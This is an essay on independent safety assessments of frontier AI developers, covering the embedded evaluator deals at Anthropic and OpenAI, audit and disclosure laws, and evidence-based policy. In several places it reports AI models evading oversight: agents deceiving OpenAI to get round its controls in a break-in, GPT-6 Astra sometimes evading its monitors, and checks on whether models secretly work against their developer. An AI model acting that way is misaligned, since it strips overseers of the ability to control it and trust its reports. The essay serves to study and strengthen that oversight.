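On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees already had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic could not veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

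Reuters reports that METR's access is the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the highest tier have employee-like access and roughly the same publication rights as the middle tier.

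SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider moving it up after its current review. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was supposed to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but the two were still working out the details in October.

A probationary period has some merit. A firm that has never handled an unreleased model might leak something by accident, and Anthropic can use a small project to learn how careful the firm is. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get promoted, and until then they need its approval for anything they publish.

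Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding customer data protects people who never agreed to the assessment. The lack of access to architecture could do more harm to the findings, because METR's Frontier Risk Report had relied on details of model design to rule out long reasoning that the models didn't write out. If Anthropic changes how its models reason, METR might now have to rely on what the company says.

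As described, though, METR's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised. The description comes mostly from Anthropic, since METR did not immediately comment to Reuters.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the people responsible. Each assessor's access depends on its task, and the tasks differ a good deal.

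| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; monitoring later, if both agree | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
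| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Access to staff | Employee-like | Staff OpenAI has approved; others after telling OpenAI | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | – | Transluce has editorial control | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow; METR can object publicly | Confidential details, but not for being unfavourable | – | Non-public information; Transluce can disclose the effect | – |
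| Exclusions | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Material withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | Published results about internal-only models | – |

The dashes reflect how unsettled some of the terms are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises METR's access as undefined and finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of all. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

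Apollo's project, the largest with a stated size, has a six-person team that will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is of the testable kind that METR's Ajeya Cotra had found to be missing, since a single clear transcript of an attempt would disprove it. Apollo can find such a transcript only if OpenAI lets it search the right records.

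Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has only the engineer's remark and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes while letting Apollo tell readers about a refusal, though they may not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

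METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this task was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. METR had also wanted to study internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

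Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of access unusually clearly. From early December, Transluce staff can work with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI must approve each staff member, and it pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish a list of what it requested and what it received.

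The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the public would not read about it in the report. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly over disputes. This is a safeguard because the committee could act on the findings, but the public still depends on the board of the company under study.

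Goodfire's role is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI debug and align models during training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it later. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, regardless of how much the public learns from it.

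### The dismissed researchers

By late November OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face break-in. He says the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three criticised the November pilots. They consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge and think such terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access. Because Altman had already promised far more, Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

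Their criticism deserves weight because they knew both the company and the earlier investigation from the inside, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. The company's position is understandable in principle, since any firm needs rules about what staff may tell outsiders, including those allowed to work inside the company. If employees could share anything they chose, OpenAI could not promise its customers or partners to keep their information confidential.

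Whoever is right, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information shared in a safety collaboration will probably hesitate to volunteer anything to an assessor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had already warned that staff might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and it recommended protecting whistleblowers in the contract. A list of staff approved to talk to evaluators might reassure the people on it, but it could make everyone else more worried about talking.

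### Whether the pilots are good enough

The pilots do not give assessors the access that Altman promised. Transluce, which negotiated the terms of its access, writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before Apollo and the employee can discuss anything substantial.

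Von Arx's complaint matters because employees tell evaluators what they have overlooked, and a company that chooses whom evaluators meet can steer them away from those gaps without refusing any request. An employee with a serious concern may also not want OpenAI to know that they raised it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, called the access "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

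The assessors' four projects cover models, tests and monitors. None checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap that may matter more than the Slack issue. Mowshowitz regards such checks as the main job of an embedded evaluator. If OpenAI skipped a required review before staff began using a new model, an assessor might notice, but nobody is assigned to check.

Still, the pilots are a large improvement on what came before. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic in March. The assessors are credible, and no law forced OpenAI to admit them. Nathan Calvin, who also criticized METR's narrow scope, said the projects were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step. Some terms, such as Transluce's editorial control and its route to a board committee,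 meet the recommendations of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The pilots lack a continuous presence and employee-level access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a leading developer can offer both, or something close to them.

OpenAI has reasons to start small other than hiding bad news. Its last embedded investigation ran three times as long as planned, and four outside groups need vetting, laptops and supervision at the same time. A company that promised everything at once might end up withdrawing access after the first leak. OpenAI could have made this argument openly by describing the pilots as a step toward Altman's pledge. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement cited the White House accord but did not mention the pledge.

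There are some signs of further progress. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. METR's second assessment, of monitoring, should be broader than the October exercise if the two sides can agree on its scope. After announcing the pilots, OpenAI also published data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.

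This access depends on OpenAI's continued consent. The contracts commit the company to six weeks with one assessor and four months with another, and it has no obligation to renew them or improve their terms.

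## Laws that compel access, audits or disclosure

OpenAI can let its assessors' contracts lapse, and Anthropic can end METR's access. A law can stop developers from making such decisions on their own, but how much evidence results depends on which decisions the law covers.

If a law only requires publication, the developer has to address a subject such as biological weapons, but it still designs the tests and chooses the wording. If the developer must report incidents to an authority, officials will learn about incidents it would rather keep private, but the public may not. An auditor with a legal right to see records can compare what a developer claims with what it did. A regulator that can demand the model itself can choose its own questions and run its own tests, which takes away most of the developer's control over the evidence.

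### Publishing and reporting in the American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

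Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all of them rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. These laws still make a developer's silence easier to interpret, because readers know the company had to assess catastrophic risks. But a company that ran a weak test can comply by describing it truthfully.

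Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act borrows many of its core duties from California and New York laws. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

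SB 315 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under the act only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident met that test for longer than the 72 hours the act allows for a report.

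Illinois exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its freedom-of-information law, so the public would learn little from them. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency will publish anonymised annual totals, which may show how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

The act also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The act doesn't list auditors among those recipients, so an OpenAI engineer worried by the dismissals of the three safety researchers would be safer reporting a broken monitor to the attorney general than to an auditor the company had hired to find such faults.

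### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Each developer chooses its own auditor, and the act doesn't create a body to license auditors or check their work.

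SB 315 lets the auditor see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, take no notes and remove nothing. An auditor can read the logs of a safety test under these conditions, but would struggle to rerun the test without access to the model, and SB 315 doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model.

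The act limits the audit mainly to whether the developer has followed its own framework and published what it should. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside testing and internal use, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them. If one company promises 20 business days of outside testing and allows only 15, while another promises only to "consider" outside testing and then decides against it, an honest auditor would have to criticise the first company for breaking its framework but not the second, even though the first did more testing. Vague promises may well be common, since Stelling and colleagues found many in companies' existing safety policies.

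The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could produce more useful evidence. For example, the auditor could find out whether the person in charge of stopping a dangerous release has the authority to do so.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The state also receives the redacted copy, so the officials who would have to object to excessive redactions generally can't see what was removed, although the act allows for the possibility that they will obtain an unredacted copy.

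The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue. The damage to a company's reputation from failing an audit would probably outweigh the penalty, so it matters who controls the redactions.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches to auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have required a frontier developer to open its records to an auditor, but a register could help with auditor quality, which Illinois has left to the market.

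### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would create a national system with two kinds of audit. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

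The FRONTIER Act would require "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The audit would be like the one in Illinois, but auditors would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill should reach only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

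An IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows its own rules. The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer therefore couldn't pass just by keeping vague promises, but the IVO would have to make very hard comparisons, such as weighing faster drug discovery against a small and disputed chance of mass death. METR's Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready to audit much simpler claims.

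A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit its methods and show its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

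The reporting timetable would remove much of a developer's influence over the findings. If an IVO finished a report on 1 March, it would send it to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. By 15 March the developer would have to tell the IVO what it planned to fix. The IVO would have a week to judge whether those plans were enough, and by 31 March the developer would have to send its response to the government and publish a redacted copy of the original report. IVOs would report at least every six months and would have seven days to report new information that overturned an earlier favourable finding.

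Developers could still redact trade secrets and their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could include the design of the monitors in which METR found gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike in Illinois, federal officials could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials. If they or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The bill doesn't give the IVO or the public the right to prompt such a review.

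The bill requires a developer to describe how it will respond to an IVO's advice, but does not require it to fix the problem. The Under Secretary could, however, write rules that make some corrections mandatory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Fines for disobeying could reach $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This power would be a considerable improvement, since most of the failures that evaluators have found so far fell far below that threshold.

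The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic might have used such a clause to challenge the export controls that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, if it could have shown that officials acted on that ground.

Developers might gain most from the section on state law, which would stop states from imposing new duties on them concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this section targets. The July text does not delay the section's start, but the federal duties to publish a framework and undergo audits would begin a year after enactment. If courts read the section as its sponsors do, states would lose these laws a year before the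 main federal duties replaced them. If Congress acted in 2027, the Illinois audits might never take place.

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already admits outside assessors has less to lose from an audit law, and a single national law would be easier to follow than separate state laws.

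### The European Commission's right to the model

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can ask the developer for access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

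These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

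Unlike the Act, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

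The second exception is reasonable because so few organisations do this work. But it could also reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, unless the Commission asks who applied and why they dropped out.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, although each company decides which applicants qualify.

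### What each law moves, and what has happened so far

| Law | Who must give what | To whom | From | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models: information, and the model for evaluation, on demand | European Commission | 2 August 2026 | Not as a rule |
| EU Code (voluntary) | Signatories with the highest-risk models: access for evaluation | Outside evaluators | August 2025 | Partly |
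| California SB 53 | Large developers: framework and risk summaries | Public | January 2026 | Yes, with redactions |
| | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | State emergency office | January 2026 | Only combined, anonymised information |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers: framework; incident reports | Public; state | January 2027 | Framework only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers: incident reports and summaries of internal risk | State agency; attorney general | January 2027 | Only combined, anonymised information |
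| | Framework; records for a yearly audit | Public; auditor the developer hires | January 2028 | Framework and audit report, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large developers: records, staff and systems for a yearly audit | Auditor the developer hires | One year after enactment | Redacted report |
| | Very large developers: the same, for continuing assessment | Licensed IVO; full reports to federal officials | One year after the first suitable licence | Redacted report |

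Suppose a developer promises to monitor all its internal agents, and the monitors fail for a week in March 2028 without causing an injury. The failure might never be disclosed under SB 53, because it may not count as an incident and the company writes its own quarterly summary. An Illinois auditor who found the gap in the logs would report a broken promise, perhaps nine months later. An IVO already working at the company could tell the government within seven days of deciding that the failure undermined the IVO's last report. The European Commission could demand the logs, but it would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong.

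Only some of these powers have been available long enough to use. The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026. A request is much less intrusive than an evaluation of the model, because the company still answers questions about itself. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason not to lie, but the Commission still has to know what to ask.

The EU is the only jurisdiction in the table with a right to test the model itself. American agencies test models by agreement, including under Executive Order 14409, though Josh Gottheimer's bill would make pre-release reviews mandatory. States can also obtain evidence through civil suits like California's against OpenAI, in which a court can order the company to hand over records that no transparency report contains.

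### Bank examiners

Inspectors of large American banks have a stronger right of access. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at the largest ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists the inspection of large banks among the precedents for on-site work, along with nuclear power and meat production.

A federal statute, 12 U.S.C. § 481, lets bank examiners examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They don't have to negotiate a list of approved staff with the bank, as Apollo Research did with OpenAI. A bank's management can dispute a finding but can't choose a different examiner the next year. Banks pay for this supervision through fees, so a company can pay for its own inspection without controlling the inspector.

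On-site supervision also requires enough qualified examiners. In June 2012 the head of the OCC, Thomas Curry, told the Senate that about 65 of its examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. METR has six people with employee-like access at Anthropic. AI developers are much smaller than JPMorgan, which had around 260,000 employees, so each would need far fewer examiners, but even a few teams of six would strain the present supply of qualified people.

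Confidentiality makes it easier for banks to cooperate. They generally can't publish their examination reports or ratings, which stops a bad rating from starting a run. Federal law also lets a bank give examiners privileged documents without losing the privilege against others. A similar provision for AI could make developers more willing to show evaluators privileged material and less afraid that a court will order them to hand over the findings.

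This secrecy is easier to justify when the inspector can act on what it finds, as a bank regulator can by ordering a bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR and Apollo have no such power, so their influence comes mostly from publishing. An AI law that copied the confidentiality of bank supervision without the regulator's powers would leave these evaluators weaker than they are now.

Bank examiners also miss things. While those 65 people were at JPMorgan, traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found in 2013 that the bank had left key data about the trading unit out of its regular reports to the OCC. The examiners had legal access and a large staff, but they missed the problem because they relied on the bank's reports. An AI auditor who reads only the summaries of a developer's monitoring could make the same mistake.

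### What an AI audit would need

Brundage and colleagues propose a private auditing industry under public supervision. Policymakers would set up an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could discipline auditors or revoke their accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar job to the Under Secretary. Illinois has no one in that role.

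Their accreditation scheme would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, because an expert on pathogens may know little about network security. Auditors could also form consortia. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment as long as they remained responsible for the whole assessment.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They say auditors should choose their own measures instead of only checking the developer's, and developers should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

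Audit findings would also expire if the assumptions behind them stopped being true. For example, if an auditor approved a company's safeguards on the assumption that agents couldn't reach the internet, the approval would lapse when the company changed that setting. Auditors would still periodically conduct deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. Automated checks would cover things that change every day, and a serious incident or new release would trigger an extra review. The Illinois audit, by contrast, happens only once a year, so its report could easily describe safeguards for models that customers no longer use.

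Besides requiring audits by law, governments can create demand for them in other ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive work such as defence or health, and make developers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reason to want an honest audit.

### Secrets, capacity and paper compliance

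Developers' worries about trade secrets apply to compulsory access as much as to voluntary access, but the American laws already allow on-site review and restrictions on copying. Companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar controls. A stronger objection is that officials who hold full reports from every leading developer become an attractive target for spies. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure way of submitting reports, but the government has trouble protecting its own networks and can't promise much more than careful handling.

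State agencies may not understand the information they receive. Illinois has assigned the work of handling it to its emergency management agency, which has more experience with natural disasters than with AI. Developers will pay fees to cover the cost, so money needn't be the main obstacle. Hiring will be harder, because people who can spot a weak evaluation could earn more working for a developer. Audits supply some expertise, but the state still needs a few people who can recognise a bad audit. The federal government might attract them more easily, although CAISI's trouble keeping a director shows that a national agency can be unstable too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would also have only 180 days to write three sets of rules.

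Under both the Illinois and federal systems, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Fathom would address this by holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, with the loss of their licence as the penalty. This works badly for rare disasters. If an IVO carelessly approved a company whose models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe over a decade. The Under Secretary would have the power to order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which would catch carelessness much sooner. Congress could also have the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers, making the system more like bank examination. Developers could then no longer pick an evaluator they trust, and would probably lose some of the informal help that comes with trust.

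Models built abroad are a harder problem for Europe than for the United States. The AI Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1. Strict rules might also encourage developers to keep their best models out of Europe for longer, though the size of the European market limits how often they can do that. The US government has more power over companies based in the United States, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly covers their internal use of models. None of these laws gives an American or European auditor a practical way to examine a Chinese developer that does no business in the auditor's jurisdiction.

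Compliance may also produce many documents but little evidence. A company can publish a long framework, hire an auditor who confirms that it followed the framework, and redact the part that explains how its monitors failed. The best safeguard is to let auditors run their own tests, as METR's employee did with Anthropic's monitors. The FRONTIER Act's right of access to "systems" could allow this. Illinois auditors would have to argue that access to "materials" includes access to systems.

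## Whether evidence-first policy can work when companies hold the evidence

A legislator voting on whether auditors may test a developer's systems might first want evidence that the systems are dangerous, but much of that evidence would have to come from the auditors. How badly this damages evidence-first policy depends on what a government does while it has no evidence, and advocates of evidence-based AI policy disagree about what it should do.

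### Waiting for evidence and seeking it

Under a wait-for-evidence policy, developers face no new rules until somebody produces strong evidence of risk. Under an evidence-seeking policy, the government requires testing, reporting or access straight away to produce evidence, and decides later whether to restrict anything.

The wait-for-evidence position appears mostly in arguments against particular bills. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen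 Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep the existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds to those of other computer systems.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Newsom as saying that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. It also describes SB 1047 as forcing developers to write safety commitments and keep to them, without dictating their content. Critics rejected the bill for lack of evidence, but such commitments normally include regular tests, so the bill would probably have produced some evidence.

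In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) call for a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy", a term they don't define. They also want more transparency, an early-warning system and perhaps a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues call the plan's milestones "unworkably vague" and criticize it for giving regulators no particular role in the registry or the monitoring.

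That criticism fits the 2024 text better than the work that followed it. In the month of his veto, Newsom commissioned a study from a group that included several of the same people. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harm. It endorses no particular bill but recommends "evidence-generating policy" and favours disclosure requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and safe harbors for outside evaluators.

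Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, signed the 2024 statement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor oppose measures such as licences for building AI models, because they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But they call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and they think monitoring how people use AI may require "evidence-seeking policies".

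Casper and colleagues distinguish more sharply between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

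All these authors now support some evidence-seeking rules, but they still disagree about how much evidence a substantive rule needs and how far a government should go to get it.

### The argument in five steps

The case against waiting runs like this:

1. Regulation should wait for credible evidence of risk.
2. Evidence is credible only if it is independent of the company under regulation.
3. Outsiders need the developer's permission to gather the decisive evidence.
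4. Developers give permission on terms that limit what outsiders can find or publish.
5. So a company can influence whether the condition for regulating it is ever met.

The argument doesn't depend on developers acting in bad faith, because a developer that keeps evaluators out purely to protect its model weights deprives the public of the same evidence as one with something to hide. If the argument works, it shows that governments can infer less from a lack of public evidence of risk than it seems, but it doesn't show that frontier models are dangerous.

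### Should regulation wait?

Governments have restricted technologies out of fear and later regretted it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it, especially when it burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products.

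Waiting for evidence works badly for sudden, large-scale harms. As Transformer points out, ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the same calculation as for a run of failed tests, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above about 28%. The engineers' warnings were better evidence than the flight record, but the record made them easier to neglect.

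One compromise is an if-then commitment, which requires a developer to have a particular safeguard in place if its model has a particular capability. For example, a developer might have to secure a model's weights against terrorists once the model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. Until then, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing. Transformer describes this as evidence-based because no restriction applies until a test result triggers it.

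An if-then rule makes the condition for regulating clearer, but somebody still has to run the test and interpret the result. Unless an outsider can run it too, the developer decides whether the condition is met. When Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating research, METR found its evidence inadequate.

Some policies avoid the problem because they don't regulate developers. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm. A government can pay for better network security in hospitals, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, without knowing anything about an unreleased model. These measures would also help against human attackers. But officials still need some idea of what the models can do before they can decide how urgently to spend the money.

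So premise 1 is reasonable for strict limits on developers, but it gets weaker as the harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. It makes little sense for rules whose purpose is to produce evidence.

### Does the evidence have to be independent?

Premise 2 is too strong. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had sometimes evaded its monitors, readers had good reason to believe it, because the company had little to gain by inventing the failure. They have less reason to accept a developer's unverified statement that its model is safe, so independence matters most when the evidence is reassuring.

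A government that waits for evidence of danger could therefore act on a developer's own report, but it would be relying on the company with the most to lose from reporting it.

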